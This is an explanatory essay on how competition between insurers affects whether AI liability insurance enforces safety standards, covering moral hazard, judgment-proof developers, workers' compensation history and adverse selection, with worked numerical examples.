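# Competition between insurers and the enforcement of AI safety standards

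## How is insurance supposed to make AI safer?

An insurer takes a payment, called a premium, and promises to pay for a certain kind of loss if it happens. Businesses buy insurance against fires, lawsuits and computer break-ins, and a market for insuring against AI mistakes is now forming. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes insurers that have begun to exclude AI losses from their policies, and start-ups and specialist insurers that offer dedicated cover to fill the gap.

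Insurance ordinarily spreads losses, so that many customers each pay a little and few face ruin. Some legal scholars think it can also reduce harm. An insurer that has to pay for the harm an AI system does has a reason to prevent it, and can charge careless customers more or refuse to cover them. Under this idea, called regulation by insurance, insurers set and enforce standards for their customers. *Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) made an influential case for the idea, but other scholars dispute it.

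### One policy, from application to claim

Suppose a company sells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf with little supervision. The agent answers customers' emails for online shops and issues refunds. Fraudsters might learn how to trick it into paying them, and the shops would then sue. If the chance of such a failure is 2% a year and it would cost the company $4 million, the expected loss (the chance multiplied by the cost) is $80,000 a year.

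The company applies to an insurer, where an underwriter decides whether to accept it, at what price and on what conditions. The insurer asks how much money the agent handles, how the company tested it and whether a person approves large refunds, because applicants know things about themselves that the insurer does not. If it charged everyone the same price, reckless companies would find the insurance cheap, while careful ones would find it expensive and gradually stop buying it, a tendency called adverse selection.

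Suppose the insurer offers a policy with a limit, or maximum payout, of $5 million and a deductible of $250,000, which the company must bear itself before the insurer pays. The policy also has an exclusion, a clause that removes government fines from cover. The refund failure would cost the insurer $3.75 million, so its expected claims are 2% of that, or $75,000 a year. It charges a premium of $120,000. Over many such customers, claims would come to 62.5% of premiums, a percentage called the loss ratio, and the rest has to pay for staff, brokers, capital and profit. The premium is 2.4% of the limit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives 0.3% to 3% as the typical range for technology errors-and-omissions insurance, which technology suppliers buy in case their product fails a client.

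Suppose the company could pay someone $20,000 a year to approve every large refund, and that this would cut the chance of failure from 2% to 1%. Without insurance, the company would do so because its expected loss would fall by $40,000 a year. With insurance at a flat price, it would not, because it would bear only the deductible, and the safeguard would save it just $2,500 a year on that. This weakening of care is called moral hazard. *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* (Parra and Winter, 2023) explains that insurers leave part of each loss with the customer for this reason.

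The insurer's most basic remedy is a risk-based premium, which rises and falls with the customer's own expected losses. Here the safeguard would halve the insurer's expected claims, and at the same loss ratio the premium would drop to $60,000. Any discount above $17,500 would make the safeguard worth its cost again. But the insurer has to know that human approval halves the risk and whether the company really uses it. With a new AI product it may know neither, since there are few past claims to learn from and the product keeps changing. Trout argues that even a premium that ignores precautions does some good, because it grows with the scale of the customer's activity and so discourages too much of it.

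An insurer that cannot put a price on a safeguard can still require it as a condition of cover, for example by refusing to insure an AI system that acts without human approval. The insurer needs to be reasonably confident that the safeguard is worth having, but it does not need an exact figure. It also needs a customer who cannot easily get the same cover elsewhere.

Prices and conditions both depend on someone checking the customer's safety. Before the policy starts, the insurer can order an audit. For AI systems, Trout recommends red-teaming, in which testers attack a live system to find out how it fails, and notes that this couldn't be done cheaply with a nuclear power plant. During the policy year, the insurer can also monitor the customer, as cyber insurers now do by continuously scanning for security weaknesses. To monitor the refund agent, it would probably need the agent's logs, notice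 of every new version, and the right to act on its findings before the year ends. The cost of these checks largely determines which customers get them. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million receive a disproportionate amount of insurers' attention. A company with a $5 million limit is more likely to be asked to fill in a form.

The insurer buys reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, to pass on part of its own risk. After a year the policy comes up for renewal, and the new terms depend on the state of the insurance market as well as the company's record. Cover is plentiful and cheap in a soft market, and scarce and expensive in a hard one. Trout suggests that the pressure to underprice in a soft market may weaken insurers' efforts at prevention, while a hard market gives them the money and leverage to ask for more prevention.

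Then the fraudsters succeed, and the company reports its $4 million loss. The insurer sends an adjuster, who finds that nobody was approving large refunds, although the company had stated on its application that somebody was. If the false answer mattered to the insurer's decision, the insurer can cancel the policy retroactively and refuse to pay. According to the Cato Institute's condensed version of Ben-Shahar and Logue's article, insurers check this late because verifying every application is expensive. They take most answers on trust and look closely only at the few customers who later make a claim. The threat of refusal is meant to keep the rest honest, but it can do that only if customers know about it, the insurer asked a question precise enough to have a false answer, and courts will uphold the refusal. Ben-Shahar and Logue admit that an insurer could deliberately write vague questions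 to have an excuse later, and they rely on courts to punish the worst cases.

*Regulation by Liability Insurance*, by Baker and Swedloff, lists seven kinds of regulatory activity that insurers carry out, including research and dealings with public regulators. Car insurers, for example, fund an institute that crash-tests new cars.

### The argument over regulation by insurance

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers have better information than regulators and courts. A government inspector sees a small sample of what an industry does, and a judge sees only what the two sides bring to court, while an insurer holds data on thousands of customers. An insurer also loses money when it gets a safety standard wrong, unlike an inspector or a judge. And it can let customers choose precautions that a regulator would simply order. Customers see how much each precaution lowers the premium and buy the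 ones that are worth it, so precautions are taken where they cost least.

Insurers can also encourage precautions that partly benefit other people. According to the Cato Institute version, car insurers often give a 20% discount to owners who install LoJack, a transmitter for tracing stolen cars. The device also deters thefts of other people's cars. Unlike a single owner, an insurer that covers many of those cars has a reason to pay for this benefit.

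Part of the case for insurance is that insurers compete. An insurer that finds a cheap way to reduce losses can require customers to use it, lower their premiums by more than it costs them, and win business from its rivals. Ben-Shahar and Logue do not claim that this always works, and they accept that an insurer's interests can differ from society's.

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz set out the case against this idea in a 2022 article on the limits of regulation by insurance. They argue that much of what insurers do to make customers careful only offsets the carelessness that insurance causes. The clearest example is a deductible, which makes customers careful about the part of a loss that isn't insured. Abraham and Schwarcz also doubt that an insurer can keep the gains from making its customers safer. It might pay engineers to find a fault in the refund agent, and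 the next year a rival that paid for none of that work could offer the improved company a lower premium. Trout reports both arguments and accepts the second, but responds to the first that even small deductibles can change behaviour out of proportion to their size.

Another difficulty is that a liability insurer pays when its customer is legally responsible for harm, so it can save money by helping the customer escape blame instead of preventing the harm. Trout gives the example of lawyers supplied by cyber insurers, who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company because the findings might be evidence of negligence. The company then learned less about how to prevent the next attack. Trout supports regulation by insurance but considers this the most severe way it can fail.

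### Trout's test

Trout's 2025 article treats the dispute as a comparison between how much care a company would take with insurance and without it. Moral hazard reduces care, while the insurer's pricing, conditions and checks increase it. Insurance reduces harm only if the increase is larger than the reduction.

Insurance can therefore improve a company's level of care only if the company's incentives would otherwise lead it to take the wrong amount. The standard case is a judgment-proof company, one that could not pay in full for the harm it causes. Suppose the refund company has only $1 million. A $4 million judgment would bankrupt it, but it would lose only $1 million, so it undervalues the safeguard even without insurance.

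| The company's situation | Its yearly saving from the $20,000 safeguard | Does it pay for the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay $4 million, no insurance | $40,000 | Yes |
| Has $1 million, no insurance | $10,000 | No |
| Either company, insured at a flat premium | $2,500 | No |
| Either company, insured at a risk-based premium | $62,500 | Yes |

On these numbers, the sceptics are right that insurance can at best restore the care it weakened at the richer company. At the poorer company, a risk-based premium leads to a safeguard that would not otherwise exist. But a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy the policy unless a client or the law requires it. The example also leaves out the future profits that the owners would lose in bankruptcy. That potential loss may make them more careful than the table implies.

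Trout finds other faults of this kind among the companies that build the most advanced AI. They are racing for market share, and each pays the full cost of safety research that its competitors can use. They may expect the government to rescue them after a disaster, and their founders tend to be overconfident. Trout concludes that insurers could help most with rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers already put some pressure on companies over defective products through what they choose to buy.

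There is little evidence that insurance reduces harm. In the pollution studies that Trout collects, insurance seems to reduce harm from rare large accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, but with frequent small releases it reduces harm weakly at best and sometimes seems to increase it. One American study found that drivers who agreed to let an insurer monitor them were already safer than others, and became 30% safer still. Trout concedes that few studies can show how much insurance itself changes behaviour, and does not estimate the net effect. Trout also works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up with a commercial interest in the answer, though it did not fund the research.

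### What workers' compensation achieved

Workers' compensation, the American system for paying employees who are hurt at work, has existed long enough to study. Price Fishback of the University of Arizona recounts that before it existed, an injured worker had to prove that the employer was negligent. Even then, the claim failed if the worker had known of the danger and accepted it, if a fellow worker had caused the accident, or if the injured worker was partly to blame. About half the families of workers killed in accidents got nothing. Between 1911 and 1920, most states began requiring employers to pay regardless of who was at fault, typically up to two-thirds of lost wages. Employers covered this obligation through private insurers, through state funds or, if they were financially sound, by themselves.

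Trout writes that insurers' inspectors and safety engineers then went to work, and that injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945. Official figures for manufacturing show a fall of only 23% over that period. According to Aldrich (2001), in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States*, the rate fell from 24.2 injuries per million hours worked in 1926 to 14.9 in 1939, a drop of 38%, then rose to 18.6 by 1945 as the wartime boom made factories more dangerous again.

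Insurers can claim some of the credit for the long decline in accidents, but not all. Aldrich attributes it to the new laws, which made accidents expensive, and to large companies that responded by guarding their machines and setting up their own safety departments. Factories also had fewer inexperienced new workers between the wars, and electrification improved their lighting and removed some dangerous power-transmission machinery. These changes had largely separate causes. Small companies did worse. They paid much the same premium whatever their accident rate, and the laws had little effect on them.

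That weakness was still present when the National Commission on State Workmen's Compensation Laws (1973) published *Occupational Safety and Workmen's Compensation*. It reported that only about a quarter of insured firms, usually large ones, could have premiums based on their own record, although these firms paid 85% of all premiums. Such premiums could also tempt firms to fight claims instead of preventing accidents. The commission cited a 1954 study by Herman and Anne Somers, who saw little evidence in most states that such premiums led to prevention, and work by Monroe Berkowitz, who found no abrupt change in injury trends when workmen's compensation laws were introduced.

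Later research is more favourable. *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation* (Moore and Viscusi, 1989) used data from 1982 and estimated that the rate of deaths at work would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation. This suggests that the incentive from premiums outweighed moral hazard, which is a success by Trout's test. But the estimate covers the whole system of benefits and premiums, so it does not isolate the effect of insurers' inspections, and the data come from almost four decades after the decline of 1926 to 1945. Insurers contributed an unknown part of that 23% decline, probably mostly at large firms whose premiums depended on their accident records.

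Those employers had a legal duty to provide for injured workers, but the refund company may have no duty to insure, and it can shop around if it wants a policy. Suppose a second insurer offers it the same $5 million limit for less money and never asks who approves the refunds. Ben-Shahar and Logue would expect the stricter insurer to win in the end, provided its standards are efficient, because its customers cost less to cover. Abraham and Schwarcz would expect rivals to profit from the stricter insurer's efforts.

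## When can a less demanding insurer win the business?

Either insurer can win, depending largely on how much of the possible loss is included in the price of the policy.

### Two offers for the same risk

Suppose a developer's AI system could fail in a way that causes $100 million of harm. The chance of this is 4% a year without safeguards and 1% with them, and the safeguards cost the developer $1 million a year. A strict insurer requires the safeguards and spends $0.3 million a year on an audit to check them. A lax insurer requires no safeguards and does no audit. Both insurers know the odds. For simplicity, assume each charges a premium equal to the claims it expects to pay, with the strict insurer adding the cost of its audit.

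If the policy covers the full $100 million, the strict insurer expects to pay $1 million a year in claims. The audit and the safeguards bring the total cost of its offer to the developer to $2.3 million a year. The lax insurer has to charge $4 million, so the developer chooses the strict insurer and saves $1.7 million.

Now suppose the policy has a limit of $20 million and the developer has nothing else to pay with. Such a developer would have little reason to insure, so suppose also that its clients require a policy of this size. The strict insurer's expected claims drop to $0.2 million, and its offer costs the developer $1.5 million in all. The lax insurer charges 4% of $20 million, or $0.8 million, and wins. Neither insurer has made a mistake or underpriced its cover. But expected harm is now $4 million a year instead of $1 million. The developer saves $0.7 million, while the victims'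 expected uncompensated losses rise from $0.8 million to $3.2 million.

The safeguards cut the chance of a claim by three percentage points, so they reduce expected claims by 0.03 × the policy limit. The safeguards and the audit together cost $1.3 million. The two offers therefore cost the same when the policy limit is about $43 million ($1.3 million / 0.03).

| Policy limit | Yearly cost of the strict offer | Yearly cost of the lax offer | Cheaper offer |
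|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $1.5 million | $0.8 million | Lax |
| $43 million | $1.7 million | $1.7 million | Neither |
| $50 million | $1.8 million | $2.0 million | Strict |
| $100 million | $2.3 million | $4.0 million | Strict |

Competition does not really cause the result at $20 million. A sole insurer would also earn less by insisting on the safeguards, because it and the developer would be spending $1.3 million to save $0.6 million in claims. A small policy can still support cheaper precautions. At this limit, any safeguard that cuts the risk as much is worth having if it costs less than $0.6 million, including the cost of checking it.

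Real premiums also pay for staff, capital and profit, which makes the strict offer somewhat more attractive. If claims come to 62.5% of premiums, as they did for the refund agent, every dollar of expected claims adds $1.60 to the premium. The break-even limit then falls to about $27 million, which is still above the policy's $20 million limit.

Even with full cover, the lax insurer could win by charging less than $2.3 million, but it would then lose more than $1.7 million a year on average. An insurer that mistakenly put the chance of failure at 2% would do this because it would think $2 million a fair price. With a $50 million policy, which is near the break-even limit, the lax insurer would win if it underpriced by only slightly more than 10%. Insurers may also underprice on purpose, for instance to gain market share.

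A strict insurer generally keeps its customers if its safeguards save more in claims than they cost and customers get enough of the saving. Standards weaken when insurers charge too little for cover, when much of the harm falls outside the policy, or when an insurer cannot keep the gains from its own safety work.

### Harm that the developer cannot pay for

The developer with the $20 million policy is judgment-proof, like the refund company with only $1 million. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyses how such a company or person would behave. If someone with $30,000 bought full insurance against a liability of $100,000, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that the victim would otherwise have borne.

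In Shavell's model, judgment-proof buyers who do not mind risk buy no insurance, and those who dislike risk buy it only if their assets are above a certain level. If the insurer can see how careful they are, those who buy insurance choose full cover and take the right amount of care. If it can't, they need more assets before insurance is worth buying, they buy only partial cover, and they generally take the wrong amount of care, probably too little.

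Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000) gives an example that closely resembles the developer's situation. A $1,000 safety device lowers the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 7%. The device is worth $3,000 to society but only $600 to an owner with $20,000 in assets. Similarly, the developer's safeguards are worth $3 million a year to society but only $0.6 million to the developer and its insurer together.

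Courts can narrow this gap by applying a negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it was careless. If a court accepted the safeguards as sufficient care, a developer that used them would owe nothing, and the safeguards would save 4% of the limit instead of 3%. The break-even limit would then fall to $32.5 million. The lax insurer would still win the business at a limit of $20 million, and the victims of any remaining accidents would get nothing.

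Trout mentions that a company close to bankruptcy may spend freely on precautions, because the money might otherwise go to the people suing it. This also favours safety, but with a 1% or 4% chance of failure it makes the safeguards only slightly cheaper.

Shavell (2005) points out that judgment-proof companies also do too much of the harmful activity. Suppose the AI system brings in $2 million a year before any of these costs. With the lax policy at $0.8 million, the developer makes a profit, so it launches the system. But the system causes $4 million a year of expected harm, and even the safe version would cost society $2.3 million, so it should not be on the market. A legally required coverage limit close to the full harm would correct this, provided that the insurer priced the risk accurately.

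Once a loss exceeds everything the company and its insurer can pay, any further harm makes no financial difference to them. An article in Noema makes this argument about AI disasters that would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible policy. If the failure in the example could cause $1 billion of harm instead of $100 million, the two offers would still cost $1.5 million and $0.8 million, but the lax policy would leave society with $40 million a year of expected harm.

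How many AI companies are in this position depends on the size of the disaster. Trout estimates that even the most heavily insured companies in any industry have less than $20 billion of cover, and uses that figure to test which AI companies could pay. Alphabet and Microsoft could, but a bill that size would probably have bankrupted smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere in 2025. A far smaller one would presumably bankrupt many firms that build products on other companies' models. For the richest developers, judgment-proofness matters only in a very large catastrophe.

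Exclusions also take harm out of the policy. In April 2026, the news site The Information reported that American state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). This figure counts requests, so we can't tell from it how many businesses have lost cover. Under an exclusion, unlike a low limit, a company that can afford the loss still has every reason to prevent it, but the insurer no longer has any reason to check whether it does.

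### When lawyers are cheaper than safeguards

A liability insurer pays only when someone can show that its customer caused the harm. Shavell notes that many injurers are never held liable, because victims cannot tell who caused the harm or because suing costs too much. This weakens incentives to prevent harm, even for companies that could pay in full. If only 40% of failures under the $100 million policy led to a payment, the strict offer would cost $1.7 million a year and the lax one $1.6 million, so the lax insurer would win despite full cover and accurate prices. A higher required limit would not help, since the policy already covers everything the developer might have to pay.

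Insurers can help create this situation. Suppose victims would normally win every case, but lawyers costing $0.5 million a year could reduce payments by 60%. The lax insurer could pay for the lawyers and charge $2.1 million. The strict offer would cost $2.3 million without lawyers and $2.2 million with them. The cheapest option would therefore be to pay for legal defence and leave the chance of an accident at 4%.

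This may be how cyber insurers came to supply lawyers who kept investigators' findings from hacked companies. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, cite a 2015 survey in which a data breach cost the average company $1.07 million in legal expenses, $990,000 in detection and investigation, and $170,000 in notifying the people affected. Insurers therefore brought lawyers in early to save money on lawsuits. They kept doing so for ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, even though these attacks led to fewer lawsuits.

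For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than sixty people, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. A court may not be able to force a company to hand over confidential communications with its lawyers, so after a cyberattack the lawyers hired the technical investigators themselves and tightly controlled the investigators' written work. Lawyers often told them not to recommend security improvements and, increasingly, not to write a final report.

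The lawyers also often refused to give insurers anything in writing. This is especially a problem for regulation by insurance, because insurers need to know which safeguards failed before they can reward good ones. The interviews are good evidence of how lawyers behave, but they cannot show how many later attacks the missing reports would have prevented.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect AI insurers to follow the same path and suggest that they might require symbolic safeguards, chosen because they look good in court. In a reply, Trout accepts the danger but argues that the law can reduce it. Rules that force companies to disclose incidents leave them less to hide, and a no-fault rule for catastrophes would remove disputes over who was careless. On the numbers above, the strict offer would again be cheaper if such a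 rule raised the share of failures that led to payment from 40% to above 43%.

In negligence cases, courts tend to judge a company's care by what the rest of its industry does. Trout points out that a single insurer covering a whole industry might therefore want every customer to meet the usual standard but have little interest in raising it. Research that revealed a better precaution could make all its customers look careless.

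### Who keeps the savings from prevention

Suppose now that the strict insurer must first spend $2 million on research to learn which safeguards to ask for. With full cover, the research is worth doing, because over two years the strict offer would cost $6.6 million, including the research, while the lax one would cost $8 million.

But Abraham and Schwarcz's objection applies here, because a rival can copy the list of safeguards in the second year and offer the same policy. The first insurer would lose its customers if it tried to recover any of the $2 million that year, so it has to charge the full amount in the first year. That brings the first year's cost to $4.3 million, compared with $4 million from the lax insurer.

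A far-sighted developer might accept this because it would still save money over the two years. But it would do better to buy the lax policy in the first year and the copied safeguards in the second, for a total of $6.3 million. Every developer therefore has a reason to wait for another developer's insurer to do the research, and possibly no insurer will do it.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes safety research as a public good that competing insurers would have to coordinate to provide. Customers may also resent safety advice, and an insurer may be liable for bad advice. A customer that has become much safer may decide it no longer needs insurance.

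This problem affects some kinds of safety work more than others. A general discovery, such as a way to make AI agents harder to trick, is easy to copy and useful for years. An audit of one developer's system goes out of date when the developer releases a new version, so a rival gains less from it. Competition therefore probably discourages research more than it discourages routine inspections. It probably also discourages precautions that protect other insurers' customers, such as fire prevention that saves the house next door.

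Trout cites research on housing insurance in Switzerland as evidence that insurers with a monopoly invest more in preventing losses. But the Swiss monopoly was public, so the lack of competition may not be the only reason. Large insurers in a competitive market can also share the cost of research, as American car insurers do with crash tests.

### Is one lax insurer enough?

A single lax insurer can attract customers who dislike other insurers' rules, but it may not bring down everyone's standards, because its capital limits how many customers it can cover. If it has enough capital to sell $1 billion of cover, it can offer fifty policies of $20 million. In a market of 500 developers, the other 450 would have to go elsewhere.

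A lax insurer with room for only fifty customers could still have some effect on the other 450. Each of them can threaten to leave, and a strict insurer does not know which of them would get one of the fifty places, so it may relax its requirements for customers it particularly wants to keep. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems, so one lax insurer could cover all of them if they accepted small policies.

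An insurer that underprices may not last long. The Cato Institute's article on repairing insurance markets argues that insurers with inadequate prices attract too much business, lose money, and then either correct their prices or disappear. When disasters are rare, this could take years, and the insurer could look successful in the meantime. An insurer with ten customers, each with an independent 4% chance of failure per year, has about a two-in-three chance of getting through its first year without a claim and about a 13% chance of getting through five. The lax insurer with the $20 million policies is in a stronger position, because its prices are correct and its losses will not drive it out.

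One less demanding insurer will find it harder to take over a large policy. A developer that wants $100 million of cover may have to buy it in layers, with one insurer paying the first $20 million of a loss, another the next $20 million, and so on. In the example, the safeguards would reduce each of the five insurers' expected claims by $0.6 million a year. If all five lowered their prices by that amount and shared one audit, the developer would save $3 million at a cost of $1.3 million. If one insurer ignored the safeguards in its pricing, the developer would still save $2.4 million. The safeguards would cost the developer more than they saved only if at least three of the five insurers ignored them.

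A developer may also be unable to avoid strict insurers. If lax insurers can together supply only $60 million of cover and a client demands $100 million, the developer has to satisfy at least one strict insurer to get the rest. This protection is weaker when losses vary in size. Most failures would cost too little to reach the upper layers of cover, so the insurers there have less reason to check for them and may leave the checking to whoever covers the first layer.

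Brokers, who shop for insurance on a customer's behalf, can make a lax offer more influential by mentioning it to every client and using it to bargain with other insurers. Schwarcz and Wolff predict that brokers and customers will press AI insurers to keep their assessments light. They say this has already happened in cyber insurance, where many insurers still rely on questionnaires to avoid upsetting clients. They also expect insurers competing in a quickly growing market to skip expensive technical assessments. If they are right, strict insurers may become lax because they expect to lose customers, even if none have left yet.

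The developer's own clients might give it a reason to choose the strict insurer. Trout argues that business customers are wary of new AI products, and that start-ups are entering the insurance market largely because a certificate or proof of insurance can reassure those customers. At the $20 million limit, the strict offer costs $0.7 million more than the lax one, so the developer would choose the strict offer if that insurer's approval brought in more than that in extra profit each year.

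For this to work, clients have to consider more than the size of the policy, because the strict and lax insurers can both provide proof of $20 million of cover. *Public Policy and Property-Liability Insurance* describes a similar problem with insurers that might not be able to pay. If no buyers can tell weak insurers from sound ones, the weak ones might drive out the sound ones by charging less, until people learn that the cover is worth little and stop buying it. A client that wants a safe product would have to ask what the insurer tested and whether it could withdraw cover if the safeguards lapsed.

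Clients also care most about harm to themselves. An online shop has good reason to ask whether an AI agent might give away its money, but much less reason to ask whether the same system could help someone attack a power grid. The people who would suffer from that attack do not choose the developer's insurer.

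## Does adverse selection punish the lax insurer?

So far the lax insurer has dealt with one developer whose risk it knew. If it instead has many customers, asks them few questions and charges them all the same price, it could suffer from adverse selection, because a stricter insurer could lure away the careful customers with a lower price.

### How a shared price unravels

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) illustrates adverse selection with the market for used cars. An owner knows whether a car is bad but a buyer can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars don't want to sell at that price. As they withdraw, the average car for sale gets worse, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw.

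In Akerlof's model, adverse selection can destroy the whole market. Suppose the values of cars to their owners are spread evenly between $0 and $20,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $10,000 will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, so nobody pays $10,000. If the price falls to $7,500, the average car on offer is worth only $5,625 to a buyer. Buyers would be overpaying for the average car at any price, so no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

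Akerlof used this argument to explain why Americans over 65 had trouble buying medical insurance. If insurers raised the price to match the risk, the healthier people would drop out and the average applicant would be in worse health. In a 1956 survey that Akerlof cites, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31% of those over 65. These figures fit the argument but don't prove it, since many people may have lost their employer's cover when they retired.

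The same could happen with AI developers. Suppose each could cause a loss of $100 million, with a yearly chance of 1% for the careful half and 4% for the careless half. An insurer that cannot tell them apart, and charges only for expected claims, needs $2.5 million a year from each. The careful developers' expected loss is only $1 million. If they would pay at most $2 million for cover, they leave, and the price for the careless ones rises to $4 million.

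### How a rival picks off the safe customers

The careful developers might pay $2.5 million if they strongly disliked risk or if a client required the cover. In *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976) showed that a rival could make the shared price unsustainable even then. In their model, customers dislike risk and differ only in their chance of an accident, which they know and insurers don't. Each customer buys one policy. Any insurer can enter the market and choose the price and amount of cover it offers.

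Suppose a rival offers the developers $90 million of cover instead of $100 million, and takes $0.25 million off the premium. Bearing the last $10 million of a loss costs a careful developer $0.1 million a year on average, and a careless one $0.4 million. Unless the careful developers are very nervous about that $10 million, they switch and the careless ones stay. The rival then collects $2.25 million from each customer and pays an average of $0.9 million in claims, while the original insurer loses money on the careless developers it has left.

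The only arrangement that could last has two policies. Careless developers buy full cover for $4 million. Careful developers pay a price that matches their lower risk, but they can buy only a little cover, because the careless would want the cheaper policy too if it covered more. The amount they can buy depends on how much all the developers dislike risk. If every developer had $200 million and a logarithmic utility function (a common way to model someone who values each extra dollar less than the last), the careful ones could buy only about $25 million of cover, for about $0.25 million. The careless gain nothing from this limit, since they pay for their own risk in full. Rothschild and Stiglitz remark that if the careless admitted being careless, others would gain and nobody would lose.

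Even these two policies may not last. If few developers are careless (fewer than about 8%, on the same assumptions), the careful ones would rather pay the same price as the careless than go without most of their cover. An insurer could then attract everyone with a single policy, but a rival could make that policy unsustainable, as before, by luring away the careful developers. In that case no set of policies is stable, so the market has no equilibrium.

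Economists have tried to repair this result by assuming insurers have more foresight. Charles Wilson supposed that insurers withdraw policies that have begun to lose money. If the original insurer withdrew the shared policy, the careless developers would turn to the rival, whose new policy would then lose money too. A rival that foresaw this would not offer the new policy. Rothschild and Stiglitz found it odd that insurers in this account drop policies but never add any. They thought such foresight suited a market with one or a few insurers better than a competitive one. It might therefore suit a new kind of insurance that few companies sell.

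John Riley proved that the original model never has an equilibrium if customers' risks vary smoothly instead of falling into two groups. Riley later suggested that insurers hold back from offering new policies because they expect rivals to respond with their own, in which case the two separate policies survive. For a lax insurer, the disagreement matters when careless customers are rare, because its shared price can last in Wilson's version but not in Riley's. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko showed in *Characterization, Existence, and Pareto Optimality in Insurance Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2018) that an equilibrium always exists if insurers and customers can choose what information to disclose.

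Where the two separate policies remain on the market, insurers sort customers by offering different prices and amounts of cover, without checking their safeguards. Careful developers end up with small policies, which give an insurer little reason to pay for prevention.

### What an audit adds

A strict insurer can do better by finding out which developers are careful. Suppose an audit costing $0.3 million a year reliably identifies them. The strict insurer can then offer them full cover for $1.3 million, saving each $1.2 million a year. The lax insurer keeps the careless developers, who each pay $2.5 million a year but have expected claims of $4 million. It therefore expects to lose $1.5 million a year on each, a loss that the careful developers' premiums used to offset.

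Strict screening can therefore give an insurer a competitive advantage if the policy is large enough. Separating careful developers from careless ones saves 1.5% of the policy limit in claims on each careful developer. At a limit of $20 million, the saving is $0.3 million, which only just covers the audit.

So far the careful developers have only changed insurers, so nobody has become safer. Safety improves when the lax insurer raises its price to $4 million to stop losing money. A careless developer that spent $1 million a year on safeguards and moved to the strict insurer would have saved only $0.2 million overall before the increase, but would save $1.7 million after it.

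But the lax insurer does not have to become strict. $4 million is the correct price for its policy, so it can keep covering anyone who will pay that. If clients require only $20 million of cover, a correctly priced lax policy is still cheaper than safeguards and strict cover together. Adverse selection therefore punishes an insurer for undercharging careless customers, but an insurer can charge them the correct price without making them more careful.

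### How long the lax insurer can last

The punishment may also take years. Suppose the lax insurer has ten independent policies at the shared price, half of them with careful developers. The chance that none of the ten has a loss in a given year is 0.99⁵ × 0.96⁵, or about 78%. The chance of five years without a loss is about 28%.

If the five careful developers leave at the start, the chance of five years without a loss rises to 36%, because the insurer holds fewer policies. If no loss occurs, it collects $62.5 million in premiums and pays no claims, even though its expected claims were $100 million. Its managers could reasonably conclude from those results that the strict insurer is wasting money on audits.

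Insurers would not learn much from a few losses either. Over five years, ten policies produce 1.25 losses on average if they cover a mix of careful and careless customers, and two if all the customers are careless. An insurer that has had one or two losses can't tell whether its customers are mixed or all careless. It would probably learn more by asking former customers why they left.

Rothschild and Stiglitz limited their model to risks that an insurer can average out over many policies, which excluded nuclear war, floods and plague, among others. AI failures may not average out either. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments, so a defect in one company's model could affect thousands of insured businesses at once. If the five careless developers always fail together,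 and the careful ones fail only in the same years, the lax insurer has an 82% chance of five years without a loss, but any loss will be at least $500 million.

### When screening fails

The strict insurer's advantage depends on how reliably its audit rejects careless developers. If the audit sometimes passes them, they all have a reason to apply, and the strict insurer has to audit more applicants and pay more claims. If the audit passed every careful developer and half of the careless ones, the strict insurer's price would rise to $2.4 million. If it passed more than 60% of the careless ones, the strict insurer would have to charge more than the lax insurer's $2.5 million, and screening would become a disadvantage.

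Even an accurate audit goes out of date. Trout and colleagues expect a customer's risk to change materially between the start of a policy and its renewal, because the customer changes its AI systems and may not update its safeguards. A developer that was careful when the insurer accepted it in January could be careless by June. This can't happen in Rothschild and Stiglitz's model, because each customer's risk is fixed.

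### Do customers know their own risk?

Customers also have to act on something the insurer doesn't know or doesn't use. If developers have no idea whether they are careful, the careful ones have no reason to object to a shared price. Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that customers don't need very good information. In their example, some people drink too much and others hardly drink at all. Drinkers know drinking is dangerous on average, even if they don't know how it affects them personally. That knowledge is enough to make a shared price unsustainable if insurers can't find out who drinks.

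But people can also misjudge their own risk. *Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* (Cohen and Siegelman, 2009) cites a study of British drivers in which those convicted of speeding or drunk driving generally rated their own chance of an accident lower than other drivers rated theirs. A careless developer with the same confidence might apply to the strict insurer in good faith.

Cohen and Siegelman reviewed the research on whether adverse selection happens in practice. The usual test is whether people who buy more cover turn out to be riskier than others who look the same to the insurer. The results vary widely between markets.

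| Market | Do people who buy more cover turn out to be riskier? |
|---|---|
| Car insurance, new drivers in France and Israel | No |
| Car insurance, experienced drivers in Israel | Yes: 36% more claims among those who chose a low deductible |
| Annuities, which pay an income for life | Yes: buyers live longer than other people |
| Life insurance | Generally no: in several studies, buyers were less likely to die |
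| Health insurance | Yes, in most studies |
| American crop insurance | Yes, for most of the products in one study |

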